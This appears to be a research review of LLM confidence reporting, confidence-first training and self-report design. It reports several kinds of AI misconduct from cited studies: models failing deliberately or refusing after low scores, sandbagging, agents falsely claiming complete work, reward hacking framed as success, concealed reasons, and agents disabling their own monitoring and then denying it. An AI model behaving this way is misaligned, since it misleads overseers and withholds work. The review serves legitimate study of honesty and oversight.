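*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* suggests that a score given after the answer reflects the model's commitment to that answer more than its chance of being right. Four models without hidden reasoning (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B) answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in a separate request. A later prompt showed them each answer again and had them choose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know" instead. The earlier prompts did not mention this choice.

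If confidence estimated correctness and nothing else, it should predict the later decision about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right. The study measured the difference:

gap = AUROC for predicting the decision − AUROC for predicting correctness

The median gap was 0.13 for confidence in words and 0.20 for confidence in numbers, but only 0.02 for the probability of the chosen option's token. That probability also identified correct answers better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for words and 0.51 to 0.68 for numbers. The part of stated confidence that token probability didn't explain still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. Four reasoning models showed the same general pattern on four sets of questions.

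Some of the gap may come from random variation that affects both the rating and the decision, since the same model makes both after reading the same answer. For a developer, the score is still a better predictor of what the model will do than of whether it is right. The study didn't ask for confidence before the answer, so it provides no evidence that an early score would be more accurate.

### Three remedies and what they give up

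Asking for confidence in a separate call after the answer keeps the request from affecting the answer, but it doesn't necessarily make the confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* compared confidence given in the same response as the answer with confidence from a second call, on 99 trivia questions. For DeepSeek Flash, AUROC was 0.956 in the same response and 0.920 in the separate call. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 0.937 and 0.959. DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight, so neither difference means much.

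DeepSeek's calibration did get worse in the separate call. Its average confidence there was 0.776, although 90.9% of its answers were correct, and its ECE was 0.133, compared with 0.029 in the same response. Rephrasing the second call's question, or asking for the probability of being wrong, changed scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

Asking for confidence in a separate call requires a second request, and the model has to read the question and answer again. If a company returns only a summary of the hidden reasoning, the developer may also be unable to pass the full reasoning to the second call, so the model has to rate the answer without it.

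A separate call doesn't by itself remove the model's bias toward its own answers. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* labels the answer "Your previous answer", and Kale's prompts also identify the answer as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend placing the answer in the user's turn instead. This takes no more compute than the separate call already does, and it doesn't require falsely claiming that the user wrote the answer. Their own prompt just presents a question "with answer".

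Lowering confidence helps an overconfident model but would make DeepSeek's confidence scores in the separate call even worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC either, so it isn't known whether changing the attribution helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. If it lowers every score by the same amount, the developer could get the same result by subtracting a constant.

The remaining remedy is to ask for confidence without any answer. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave three models batches of ten science questions and asked how many they could answer correctly, using a different prompt to get the answers themselves. For comparison, the models answered ten questions and then estimated how many they had got right, or answered with a confidence score in the usual way. The table shows average ECE across nine combinations of subject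 and difficulty.

| Model | Answer with a confidence score | Answer ten, then estimate | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0% | 24.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2% | 38.7% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 17.9% | 13.2% |

(The published averages for Claude and GPT-4o are swapped, and the table corrects this using the results by subject. The 58.4% reduction in ECE that the paper reports for GPT-4o is therefore Claude's. GPT-4o's was 43%.)

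The middle column is the fairest comparison, because a count out of ten is easier to estimate than the chance of getting a single question right. Compared with that column, leaving out the answers still cut Claude's ECE by almost two-thirds and GPT-4o's by about a quarter. Accuracy differed by no more than three points between the two conditions in 26 of 27 comparisons.

The method seems to work mainly by lowering the confidence estimates. It helped most on expert-level questions, where the models were badly overconfident. But on college biology, where Llama and Claude got about 90% of the answers right, it raised Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.0% to 17.1% and Claude's from 7.9% to 17.1%.

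This only appears to contradict Kale's finding that confidence is usually better after the answer. Xu and colleagues measured only calibration, on older models and for whole batches of questions, so their results don't show whether the estimates help to find the wrong answers. Kale also collected scores before the answer, but for single questions, and these show how hard it is to find wrong answers at that stage.

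### Which position suits which decision

An early score suits decisions the developer must make before the model answers, such as whether to send a question to a stronger model, allow more computation or search for documents. These decisions depend on P(correct | question). Kale puts the cost of a later score at 2.3 to 2.5 times that of an early one, including the cost of generating the answer. That difference matters only if the early score might lead the developer to skip the answer, because generating the answer accounts for most of the extra cost.

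In document searches, some evidence suggests that asking for confidence after the answer can make the score less useful. Liu and colleagues gave four models either a relevant document or an unrelated one with each trivia question. Confidence stated without answering was higher with the relevant document in 78.6% of cases, compared with 65.9% for confidence stated after answering. The researchers suggest that an answer based on the wrong document may mislead the model. However, Qwen2.5 3B's scores were better after answering. Both kinds of score were poor at distinguishing a correct document from one with altered facts.

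Confidence scores that a model states before answering are weak, so a developer with access to the activations should consider a question-only probe. A developer without that access can accept a rough score or train the model to give better ones, with rewards suited to whether the score comes before or after the answer.

A later score suits decisions about a particular answer, such as whether to show it or have a person check it. In the algebra example, if a check costs $1 and an uncaught error costs $4, checking is worthwhile whenever confidence is below 75%. The early score is 60% on every problem, so the developer would check all 100 answers for $100. With the later score, the developer would spend $50 checking only the answers rated 30% and lose $20 to five missed errors among the rest, for a total of $70.

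The bias toward the model's own answers matters most when the developer uses a fixed threshold like this one. If the bias raises every score equally, it doesn't change which answers rank lowest, so a developer who can check only the 20 least certain answers a day can ignore it. A developer who uses a fixed threshold should set it from answers already known to be right or wrong, collected with the same model and the same wording of the confidence request. The questions used for this should also resemble the real ones. In Kale's October study, translating questions into Marathi changed calibration little, but calibration was much worse on 201 questions about local news.

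When deciding whether to let a model say "I don't know", a developer can use a confidence score given after the answer to predict what the model will choose, but the score is a poorer guide to whether that choice is right. For multiple-choice questions, token probabilities are a better check of correctness where they are available. An estimate for a whole batch of questions, made without answering them, can help the developer decide whether a model is suited to that type of question at all. But if the developer has even a few dozen questions with known answers, measuring the model's accuracy directly is more reliable than asking for an estimate.

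## Training a model to state confidence first

Training a model to give better confidence scores before it answers also affects its answers, because the reward shapes what the model writes after each score. A badly chosen reward can teach a model to give a low score and then answer incorrectly to match it.

### How CoCA trains the score and the answer

The usual method is reinforcement learning on groups of sampled responses. The model answers each question several times, and a program gives every response a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that score above their group's average and lowers it for the rest.

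Li and colleagues adapted this to confidence-first responses in a method called CoCA. The model writes its score *s*, from 0 to 1, then reasons and answers. A program marks the answer right (*c* = 1) or wrong (*c* = 0). The share of right answers in the group, an estimate of P(correct | question), becomes the target for every score in that group. Each response then earns two rewards:

answer reward = *c*

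confidence reward = −(*s* − group success rate)²

If 12 of 16 responses are right, the target is 0.75. A response that declared 0.70 then gets a confidence reward of −0.0025, and one that declared 0.95 gets −0.04, regardless of whether either answer was right. The target changes during training because it comes from the model's latest responses.

CoCA uses the confidence reward to adjust only the probability of the confidence tokens, and the answer reward to adjust only the probability of the tokens that follow them.

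### Why a shared reward discourages trying

Without separate credit, every token in the response shares one reward. Take a simple version in which the target is the correctness of the response's own answer:

reward = *c* − (*s* − *c*)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *s*)², or 2*s* − *s*², and a wrong answer earns −*s*², so a right answer earns 2*s* more. Without the accuracy reward, a right answer earns −(1 − *s*)² and a wrong one still earns −*s*², so the difference is 2*s* − 1.

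| Declared score | Gain from being right, with accuracy reward | Gain from being right, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.10 | 0.200 | −0.800 |
| 0.003 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The model states its confidence, *s*, before it answers, so *s* is fixed while it writes the answer. When *s* is near zero, answering correctly adds almost no reward. Without an accuracy reward, a wrong answer gets more reward than a correct one whenever *s* is below one half.

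Under the shared reward with an accuracy term, giving up is not the best overall strategy. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average if it declares *p* honestly, and nothing if it declares zero and fails. But once the model has declared a low score, training does little to encourage it to answer correctly anyway.

With separate credit, the answer tokens get a reward of 1 for a correct answer, whatever the confidence score. However, the confidence tokens get no direct penalty if writing a low score makes the model answer worse. Training still teaches the model to answer correctly after a low score, but only if the model writes low scores often enough.

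### Models that learned to give up

Li and colleagues saw a failure of this kind when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two stages, first for accuracy alone and then for confidence alone. In the second stage, the confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter. In one question, the model had to find *x* given that the vectors (2, 1) and (*x*, −1) are parallel. The correct answer is −2, but the model declared a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context. On a short trigonometry question, it declared 0.005 and said the instruction was unclear. Both scores were accurate because the model then declined to answer.

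The derivation above illustrates the incentive but doesn't reproduce this experiment, because CoCA's target is the group success rate. One response's answer moves that rate by only 1/*G* in a group of *G* responses. If the whole response shares the confidence reward, being right changes its reward, relative to the group's average, by:

2 × (*s* − average score in the group) ÷ *G*

In a group of 16 with an average score of 0.5, a response that declared 0.1 loses 0.05 if it is right. This still pushes the model toward failure, but only weakly and only for scores below the group's average. Another effect may have mattered more. If the model already tends to decline to answer after declaring a low score, rewarding low scores on questions it often fails also reinforces declining, which lowers the success rate further.

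The two examples also don't show that the low score caused the refusal. The model may instead have learned to refuse nearly everything and to predict this correctly. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could insert "0.95" into its responses and check whether it then solves the problems.

A model that states its confidence after answering can also give up, by failing on purpose and then declaring zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer first, using several reward weights and applying the reward to all tokens. Some of the reading questions lacked one or both of the sources needed to answer them. The table shows accuracy after training.

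| Questions | Accuracy reward only | Both rewards, equal weight | Confidence weight doubled | Confidence reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, sources complete | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| Reading, one source missing | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| Reading, both sources missing | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hardest third | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BigMath, hardest third | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 0.0% |

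With the doubled weight, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being correct receives an average reward of *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half. Giving up yields zero, so the model scores higher by giving up on any question it usually gets wrong. Tan and colleagues found responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and the relative loss on the reading questions was largest where sources were missing.

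Admitting ignorance is reasonable when the sources are missing, so part of that loss may be welcome. But the model also lost about a sixth of its right answers when the sources were complete, and it lost all of its right answers on DeepMath. The same reward did no visible harm on BigMath, which shows that training doesn't always lead a model to the strategy its reward favors.

### What separate credit improved

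Equal weights already protected accuracy in Tan and colleagues' experiments, so a developer may not also need separate credit. Li and colleagues tested this by training the 7B model for half a pass through the data, either with separate credit or with both rewards applied to the whole response.

| | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, shared | AUROC, separate | AUROC, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.90% | 52.75% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
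| Code | 77.49% | 77.41% | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Factual questions | 28.95% | 29.20% | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Sharing the rewards didn't reduce accuracy. Shared training was more accurate in mathematics, mostly because it solved four problems in a set of 30 from competitions, while training with separate credit solved one. Separate credit improved the confidence scores rather than accuracy. On code, the scores from shared training ranked answers hardly better than chance. Separate credit had a similar benefit in mathematics, although the averages don't show it. It raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.66 on GSM8K and from 0.73 to 0.86 on MATH-500.

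This may happen because the confidence rewards vary much less than the answer rewards. If all the confidence scores in a group lie between 0.70 and 0.80 and the target is 0.75, their rewards differ by at most 0.0025, while the answer rewards differ by 1. With shared credit, training then reinforces a score mainly because the answer after it happened to be right. CoCA compares the confidence rewards only with each other and rescales them by their spread, so small differences still affect training.

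*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that separate credit protects accuracy too. Making an overconfident model's high-confidence responses rarer can improve its calibration, but it also lowers accuracy, because those responses are right more often than the others. Ma and colleagues gave separate rewards to the reasoning and to a confidence score placed after it. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained this way matched the accuracy of accuracy-only training and beat RLCR by 4.3%. RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues, also puts the score last but uses the shared reward derived above.

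Sharing credit between the answer and the confidence score seems to lower accuracy by varying amounts. Finlay and colleagues compared RLCR without separate credit to accuracy-only training and found it only 0.3 points less accurate at 7 billion parameters and 0.7 points less at 30 billion. The case for separate credit is therefore stronger for improving the confidence score than for improving the accuracy of the answer.

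### What CoCA gains and what it costs

Li and colleagues also compared CoCA with RLCR, which has to finish the answer before it gives a score.

| | Tokens before the score is available, CoCA | RLCR | AUROC, CoCA | RLCR | Accuracy, CoCA | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 | 840 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 49.90% | 49.01% |
| Code | 10 | 209 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 77.49% | 74.52% |
| Factual questions | 10 | 122 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 28.95% | 25.16% |

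Li and colleagues call the differences in AUROC small, although 0.73 against 0.85 seems large. Most of that gap comes from two sets of 30 competition problems, and on one of them CoCA had only one correct answer to rank against the wrong ones. The two methods tied at 0.66 on GSM8K, and RLCR led by 0.91 to 0.86 on MATH-500.

CoCA appears to reduce accuracy slightly. Models trained with it were less accurate than models trained only for accuracy, without a written score, in eight of nine combinations of model size and task. The difference was 0.9 to 2.6 points in seven combinations and 10.4 points for the 1.5B model on code. The 3B model's very large drop in accuracy on code, described earlier, nearly disappeared after CoCA training (67.38%, compared with 69.03% without a score). A model may need practice at answering after writing a score, which accuracy training without that format doesn't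 provide.

Li and colleagues trained only on mathematics, but the model's confidence scores carried over to other tasks better than a probe's did. For the 7B model, the probe's AUROC was higher in mathematics (0.84 against 0.71 for CoCA), but CoCA's was higher on code (0.72 against 0.62) and factual questions (0.69 against 0.64).

A model trained with CoCA gives low confidence scores far more often than one without that training, but Li and colleagues did not insert scores to test whether a higher or lower score changes the model's answers.

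### CALIBER's two scores

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, has the model write one confidence score before it reasons and another after it answers. The target is the group success rate for the first score and whether that particular answer is right for the second. The rewards for accuracy, format and the two scores have equal weight, and all tokens share the total.

CALIBER should avoid the incentive to give up after a low early score, even though it doesn't use separate credit. If the later score is *q*, a correct answer earns 1 more than a wrong one from the accuracy reward and 2*q* − 1 more from the later confidence reward, or 2*q* in total, ignoring the small effect on the group rate. The model gives *q* after working on the problem, so a response that starts with 5% confidence can still end with 95% and earn nearly the full reward.

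In one of Finlay and colleagues' examples, the 7B model was asked how many ways ten non-crossing chords can pair 20 points on a circle. It declared 30% confidence, recognized that the problem involved Catalan numbers, correctly answered 16,796 and finished at 70%. In another example, it started at 80%, failed to find a whole-number solution, guessed, and dropped to 30%. These are selected cases, but they show that the model's final confidence can differ from the confidence it first declared.

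Training starts with a warm-up that rewards only the early score and the format, for 400 of the 500 steps at 7B and 100 at 30B. Without it, the early scores collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. This happened because similar scores earn nearly identical rewards, and the rewards tied to individual answers outweigh those small differences. The same imbalance weakens shared credit in CoCA. The warm-up lets the model develop a range of scores before the other rewards are added.

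The warm-up resembles the confidence-only stage in which CoCA's model stopped answering, yet CALIBER's final accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of accuracy-only training, perhaps because accuracy training followed the warm-up and could have reversed any loss of accuracy. CALIBER also gives no reward to a response from which the program can't extract an answer, which rules out the simplest refusals but not deliberate wrong answers.

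Finlay and colleagues then swapped the two targets, training the early score on the individual answer and the later score on the group rate. The table gives the ECE of the later score.

| Questions | 7B, matched | 7B, swapped | 30B, matched | 30B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| GPQA | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
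| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

Matched targets gave better calibration on all three sets unlike the training data. For the early score, however, the swap adds noise without changing what the model should say, because the squared error against individual outcomes is smallest, on average, at the success rate. The swap affects the later score more, because the model must now match that score to its success rate on the question even when it can see that this answer is wrong. The training schedules may also contribute at 30B, because the swapped run had a first stage of 400 steps and CALIBER's had only 100.

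CALIBER's published calibration results use only the later score. The early score is much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, especially in the larger model. On mathematics, the 30B model's early scores averaged 0.936 for right answers and 0.912 for wrong ones, while its later scores averaged 0.868 and 0.646. On SimpleQA, where it answered about 5% of questions correctly, both early averages were about 0.88. A developer who used those early scores to choose which questions to send to a stronger model would gain almost nothing.

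### Accuracy after confidence-first training

Finlay and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence on whether training a model to state its confidence first makes it less accurate. They trained every method from the same checkpoint, on the same data and for the same number of steps. Their confidence-first method is CoCA without separate credit. The results on mathematics are below.

| Training | Accuracy, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
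|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 78.9% | 0.502 | 83.3% | 0.528 |
| Confidence-first | 80.1% | 0.681 | 82.8% | 0.508 |
| Confidence-last (RLCR) | 78.6% | 0.753 | 82.6% | 0.807 |
| Both (CALIBER) | 78.0% | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.797 |

Models trained to state confidence first were 1.2 points more accurate than models trained only for accuracy at 7B, and 0.5 points less accurate at 30B. With 1,000 test questions, chance could explain either difference. On the other question sets, the confidence-first models were more accurate in five of six comparisons, including by 4.7 points on TriviaQA at 30B. These results show no sign that confidence-first training makes a model less accurate.

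The 30B result is weak evidence about the effect of informative scores, though. If that model wrote nearly the same number every time, as Finlay and colleagues suspect, its answers could not have varied with the score. The 7B result is more useful because that model's scores carried some information and its accuracy still held up.

The results for the two models don't show how many individual answers changed. The accuracy-only model also had to state its confidence, so the comparison lacks an answer-only condition. Finlay and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint for its calibration on the same test questions and discarded malformed responses before measuring accuracy. These figures are therefore evidence against a large average loss of accuracy, but it is still worth running the test with inserted scores on the finished model.

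The results may not extend to agents that work through many steps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that existing methods of this kind train confidence in a single answer, not in an agent's eventual success on a long task.

### Confidence training and self-checking

Training on confidence can also lead a model to check its work. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) sampled ten solutions per school mathematics problem and used the share that were right as the confidence label. They trained two small models to write that label after their answer. The training targeted only the confidence tokens and included no examples of checking.

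After training, about 20% of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's responses included self-checking, up from less than 1.5%. Responses with low scores were longer and contained phrases such as "let me double-check". Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3% on the school problems and from 41.2% to 56.6% on MATH-500, which the model hadn't trained on. Random labels removed most of the gain on the school problems, so the information in the labels mattered.

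In this format the confidence score comes last, so it can't influence the reasoning before it, although the paper's title suggests that stating confidence triggers the checking. More likely, training the model to predict its errors changed weights that it also uses for reasoning. Harder problems would then lead to both more checking and lower confidence scores.

Jang and colleagues also tried placing the confidence request before the reasoning. Accuracy fell below the untrained model's, and it fell sharply unless they penalized the model for drifting from its original reasoning and answers. They suggest that the model learned to express uncertainty at the expense of solving the problem, which would resemble the failures described above. But the prompt they print for this condition still shows the score after the answer, so it is unclear whether the score itself or only the request came first.

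Jang and colleagues had more success using a low score as a reason to try again. When the trained model gave a low score, they used a new prompt to tell it that its confidence was low and ask for a different approach. Accuracy rose by 55 percentage points on the 143 questions scored at 10 and by 21 points on the 29 scored at 30. Some of this gain may come from the second attempt itself, since they report no control that repeats the question without mentioning confidence.

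## Designing a self-report that neither binds nor flatters the answer

Developers also want models to report on their own conduct: whether they followed instructions, took a shortcut, used a hint or failed at the task. This requires a self-report channel, which is a fixed place in the response or a separate request reserved for the report. A promise made before the work becomes part of the text the model works from, and the model may then keep it or merely write later that it did. A report written after the work can draw on what happened, but the model may use it to defend the result.

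### Promises and forecasts

Models promise good conduct so readily that their promises do little to predict what they will do. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), a judge model rated, from 1 to 5, how firmly agents committed to compliance before a test. Every run scored at least 4. The agents still failed to comply under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model, and their promises did not predict which runs would fail.

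In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told models to open files one at a time, without scripts. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions but ignored the instruction every time. Removing the tools that let models delegate the reading raised compliance from 0% to 75%.

A chatbot that runs only when the user writes cannot keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Empty Commitments*. They found that four open models with no tools made promises they could not keep, or claimed to have already done the task, in 45.9% of responses. Telling the models how they ran cut this rate nearly in half.

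These studies compare promises with conduct, so they don't show whether promising changed the conduct. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It found that nine models departed from a publicly announced move in about 56.6% of game scenarios. The study went through every combination of announcements, so the announcements were closer to inserted declarations than to promises the models chose.

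Researchers can ask a model to forecast what it would do without asking it to commit to doing it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) varied the conditions and measured how often models gave in to pushback, lied under pressure or exploited flawed tests, among other behaviours. They then compared several ways of predicting those rates.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
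|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' answers mostly described AI assistants in general. Asking a model about itself mainly biased its predictions in its own favour, lowering the predicted rate of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points when the model had only a description and by 9 points when it had the questions. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

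Researchers still dispute whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. It also describes the reply that models are just better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself.

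*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found stronger links, with stated intentions correlating at 0.56 with honest behaviour and at 0.47 with behaviour on a test of sycophancy. These links held within each model, but the estimates for differences between models were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, which fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that the answers are generic. If a model states an intention and then acts in the same session, stating the intention may also have influenced the act. Collecting the two in separate sessions, as the study did in one comparison, rules that out.

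### What agents write after the work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, then checked the tool-call records to see which files the models had opened. They counted a file as opened if the model had read even one line of it. The agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those runs they explicitly claimed a complete review, in 213 they did not mention the gap, and in 152 they admitted it.

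An agent's claim to have reviewed every file was therefore very weak evidence that it had. Agents made 775 such claims, but only 366 runs covered every file, so at least 409 of the claims (53%) were false. Agents that made a false claim also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

Late reports can also present misconduct as an achievement. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), judges classed 681 runs as reward hacking, which means gaining credit through a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In 42.7% of those runs, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes a real case of an unreliable late report. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one of them then denied doing so.

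Reports on reasons are no more reliable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into its hidden reasoning telling it to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein, for a reason that was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (propagandists had misused his name). They then asked the model why he was missing.

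| Model | Item left out, extreme reason | Reason disclosed | Item left out, plausible reason | Reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | 5.1% | 56.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9% | 17.9% | 92.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 1.0% | 86.1% | 14.2% |

The models disclosed the respectable reason far more often than the shameful one. When they didn't disclose the real reason, they usually made up another. The disclosure rates appear to cover all runs, including those in which the model listed the item anyway, so DeepSeek-R1 could have disclosed the respectable reason for as many as 63% of the lists that changed.

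Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, looked for something like a commitment effect in a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. They reduced the agent's plan, its actions and its final report to sequences of action types, such as reading and writing. Divergence was the share of the plan that the agent didn't carry out in order. They then computed:

repair index = share of the report that matches the plan − share of the report that matches the actions

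The index rose with divergence (a correlation of 0.55), and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back toward an abandoned plan. But part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If the agent carries out its whole plan in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the actions, so the index can't be above zero. In general:

repair index ≤ divergence × (steps in the plan ÷ steps in the report)

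The ceiling rises with divergence even if the agent ignores its plan when writing the report. Repeating the analysis with reports swapped between sessions would show how much of the correlation is real.

### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train better self-reports, which the model gives after it answers. A system message prompts the model to write a confession, in which it lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and get more for admitting that it cheated.

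In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it added "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why the model wouldn't simply learn to fool the second grader too. On a hard programming task, an honest attempt might pass 10% of the time and a hack 50%, so hacking pays. Admitting the hack is easy, because the model can point to what it did and the grader can check it. Honesty earns more in the confession whenever:

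P(grader accepts a true admission) > P(grader accepts a false denial)

By the same inequality, the method could fail if the grader can find no trace of misconduct. The grader might then accept 95% of false denials but only 90% of true admissions, and training would reward lying.

OpenAI tested the idea by training a model against a weak grader on word-count tasks like the letter. The model learned to fool the grader in its answers, so the grader missed violations more often. The confessions became more accurate even though the same grader scored them, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all its violations. A miscounted sentence is easy to check once someone points it out, so this test favours honesty.

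The main result comes from a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess was 4.4%. This figure covers all runs, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of violations that it failed to confess is:

share not confessed = 4.4% ÷ share of runs with a violation

If the model broke its instructions in half of the runs, it failed to confess 8.8% of its violations. If it broke them in a tenth of the runs, it failed to confess 44%. Developers comparing confession methods should ask for the share of violations that went unconfessed on each test, since the overall average can be low simply because the model rarely broke its instructions.

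Most failures to confess came from confusion, for instance when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confessions also worked when the model answered without a chain of thought.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training changed the confessions little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say that its misbehaviour had made it fail an instruction, and less likely to say it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, in which the model has a motive to answer badly because a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of these cases the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say why.

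They also gave confessions to a monitor, a model that looks for misbehaviour. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions improved detection in some cases. Many of those tests concerned whether a hint had influenced the answer, which the confession format doesn't cover. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may confess honestly to what developers ask about and still leave out problems the developers didn't think of. OpenAI also describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data.

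### What to report and when

The safest questions are about acts that leave a record, such as which files the agent opened, which tests it ran and which instructions it didn't follow. Experiments support this choice, since models explained their reasons poorly in Hao and colleagues' study and described their general tendencies poorly in Blandfort and Pawar's. A fixed list of questions can miss an unexpected problem, so the form should also have an open field for anything else that went wrong. This recommendation is based on a warning from Barak and colleagues, not on a test.

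General questions about guilt can produce false admissions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested 14 models trained to have hidden quirks, and the confession rate varied greatly with the wording of the question. A control model with no such quirk also gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession. The developer should therefore ask for evidence with each admission, as with each claim of success.

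A report on conduct has to come after the work, because the model can't describe what it hasn't yet done. Gomez (2026) found in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* that a reporting channel open during the work can do more. Eight models worked on nine programming problems with faulty tests. Some had a tool for reporting the fault, some had a written policy against reward hacking, and some had both.

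| Condition | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The share of problems solved hardly changed (50.6% with neither the tool nor the policy, 52.5% with both). A developer would welcome this reactivity, because the tool gave the agent an acceptable alternative to cheating. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more when it had only the tool or only the policy, but this may be chance because each condition had only 45 runs. The tool was for reporting faults in the tests, so a tool for admitting the agent's own misconduct might not have the same effect.

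Evidence on when to ask for an estimate of success is mixed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 100 programming tasks. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or after reading the finished code. In a third condition, the agent had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

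| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Estimates made before the attempt ranked tasks slightly better in all three models, but none of the differences was significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassured the agents that read it. By contrast, *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found that all eight models it tested as agents in a physical or simulated space judged the outcome more accurately after the task than before it, though they remained overconfident. Those agents assessed their own work, while Kaddour and colleagues' agents assessed code that another agent had written, so the studies differ in more than the task.

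### Context and reward

If the late report comes in the same conversation as the work, the model can draw on everything it wrote and on the activations behind it. Barak and colleagues expect this to make confessions more accurate but have not tested it. But the model also sees its earlier promises and claims, and may defend them. Asking in a new conversation avoids this, but the model then knows only what the developer passes on, which may not include its hidden reasoning. The case for a new conversation also rests partly on inference from confidence research, which finds that models rate an answer more highly when the prompt presents it as their own.

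A reasonable compromise is to collect the report in the same conversation and check it in a new one.

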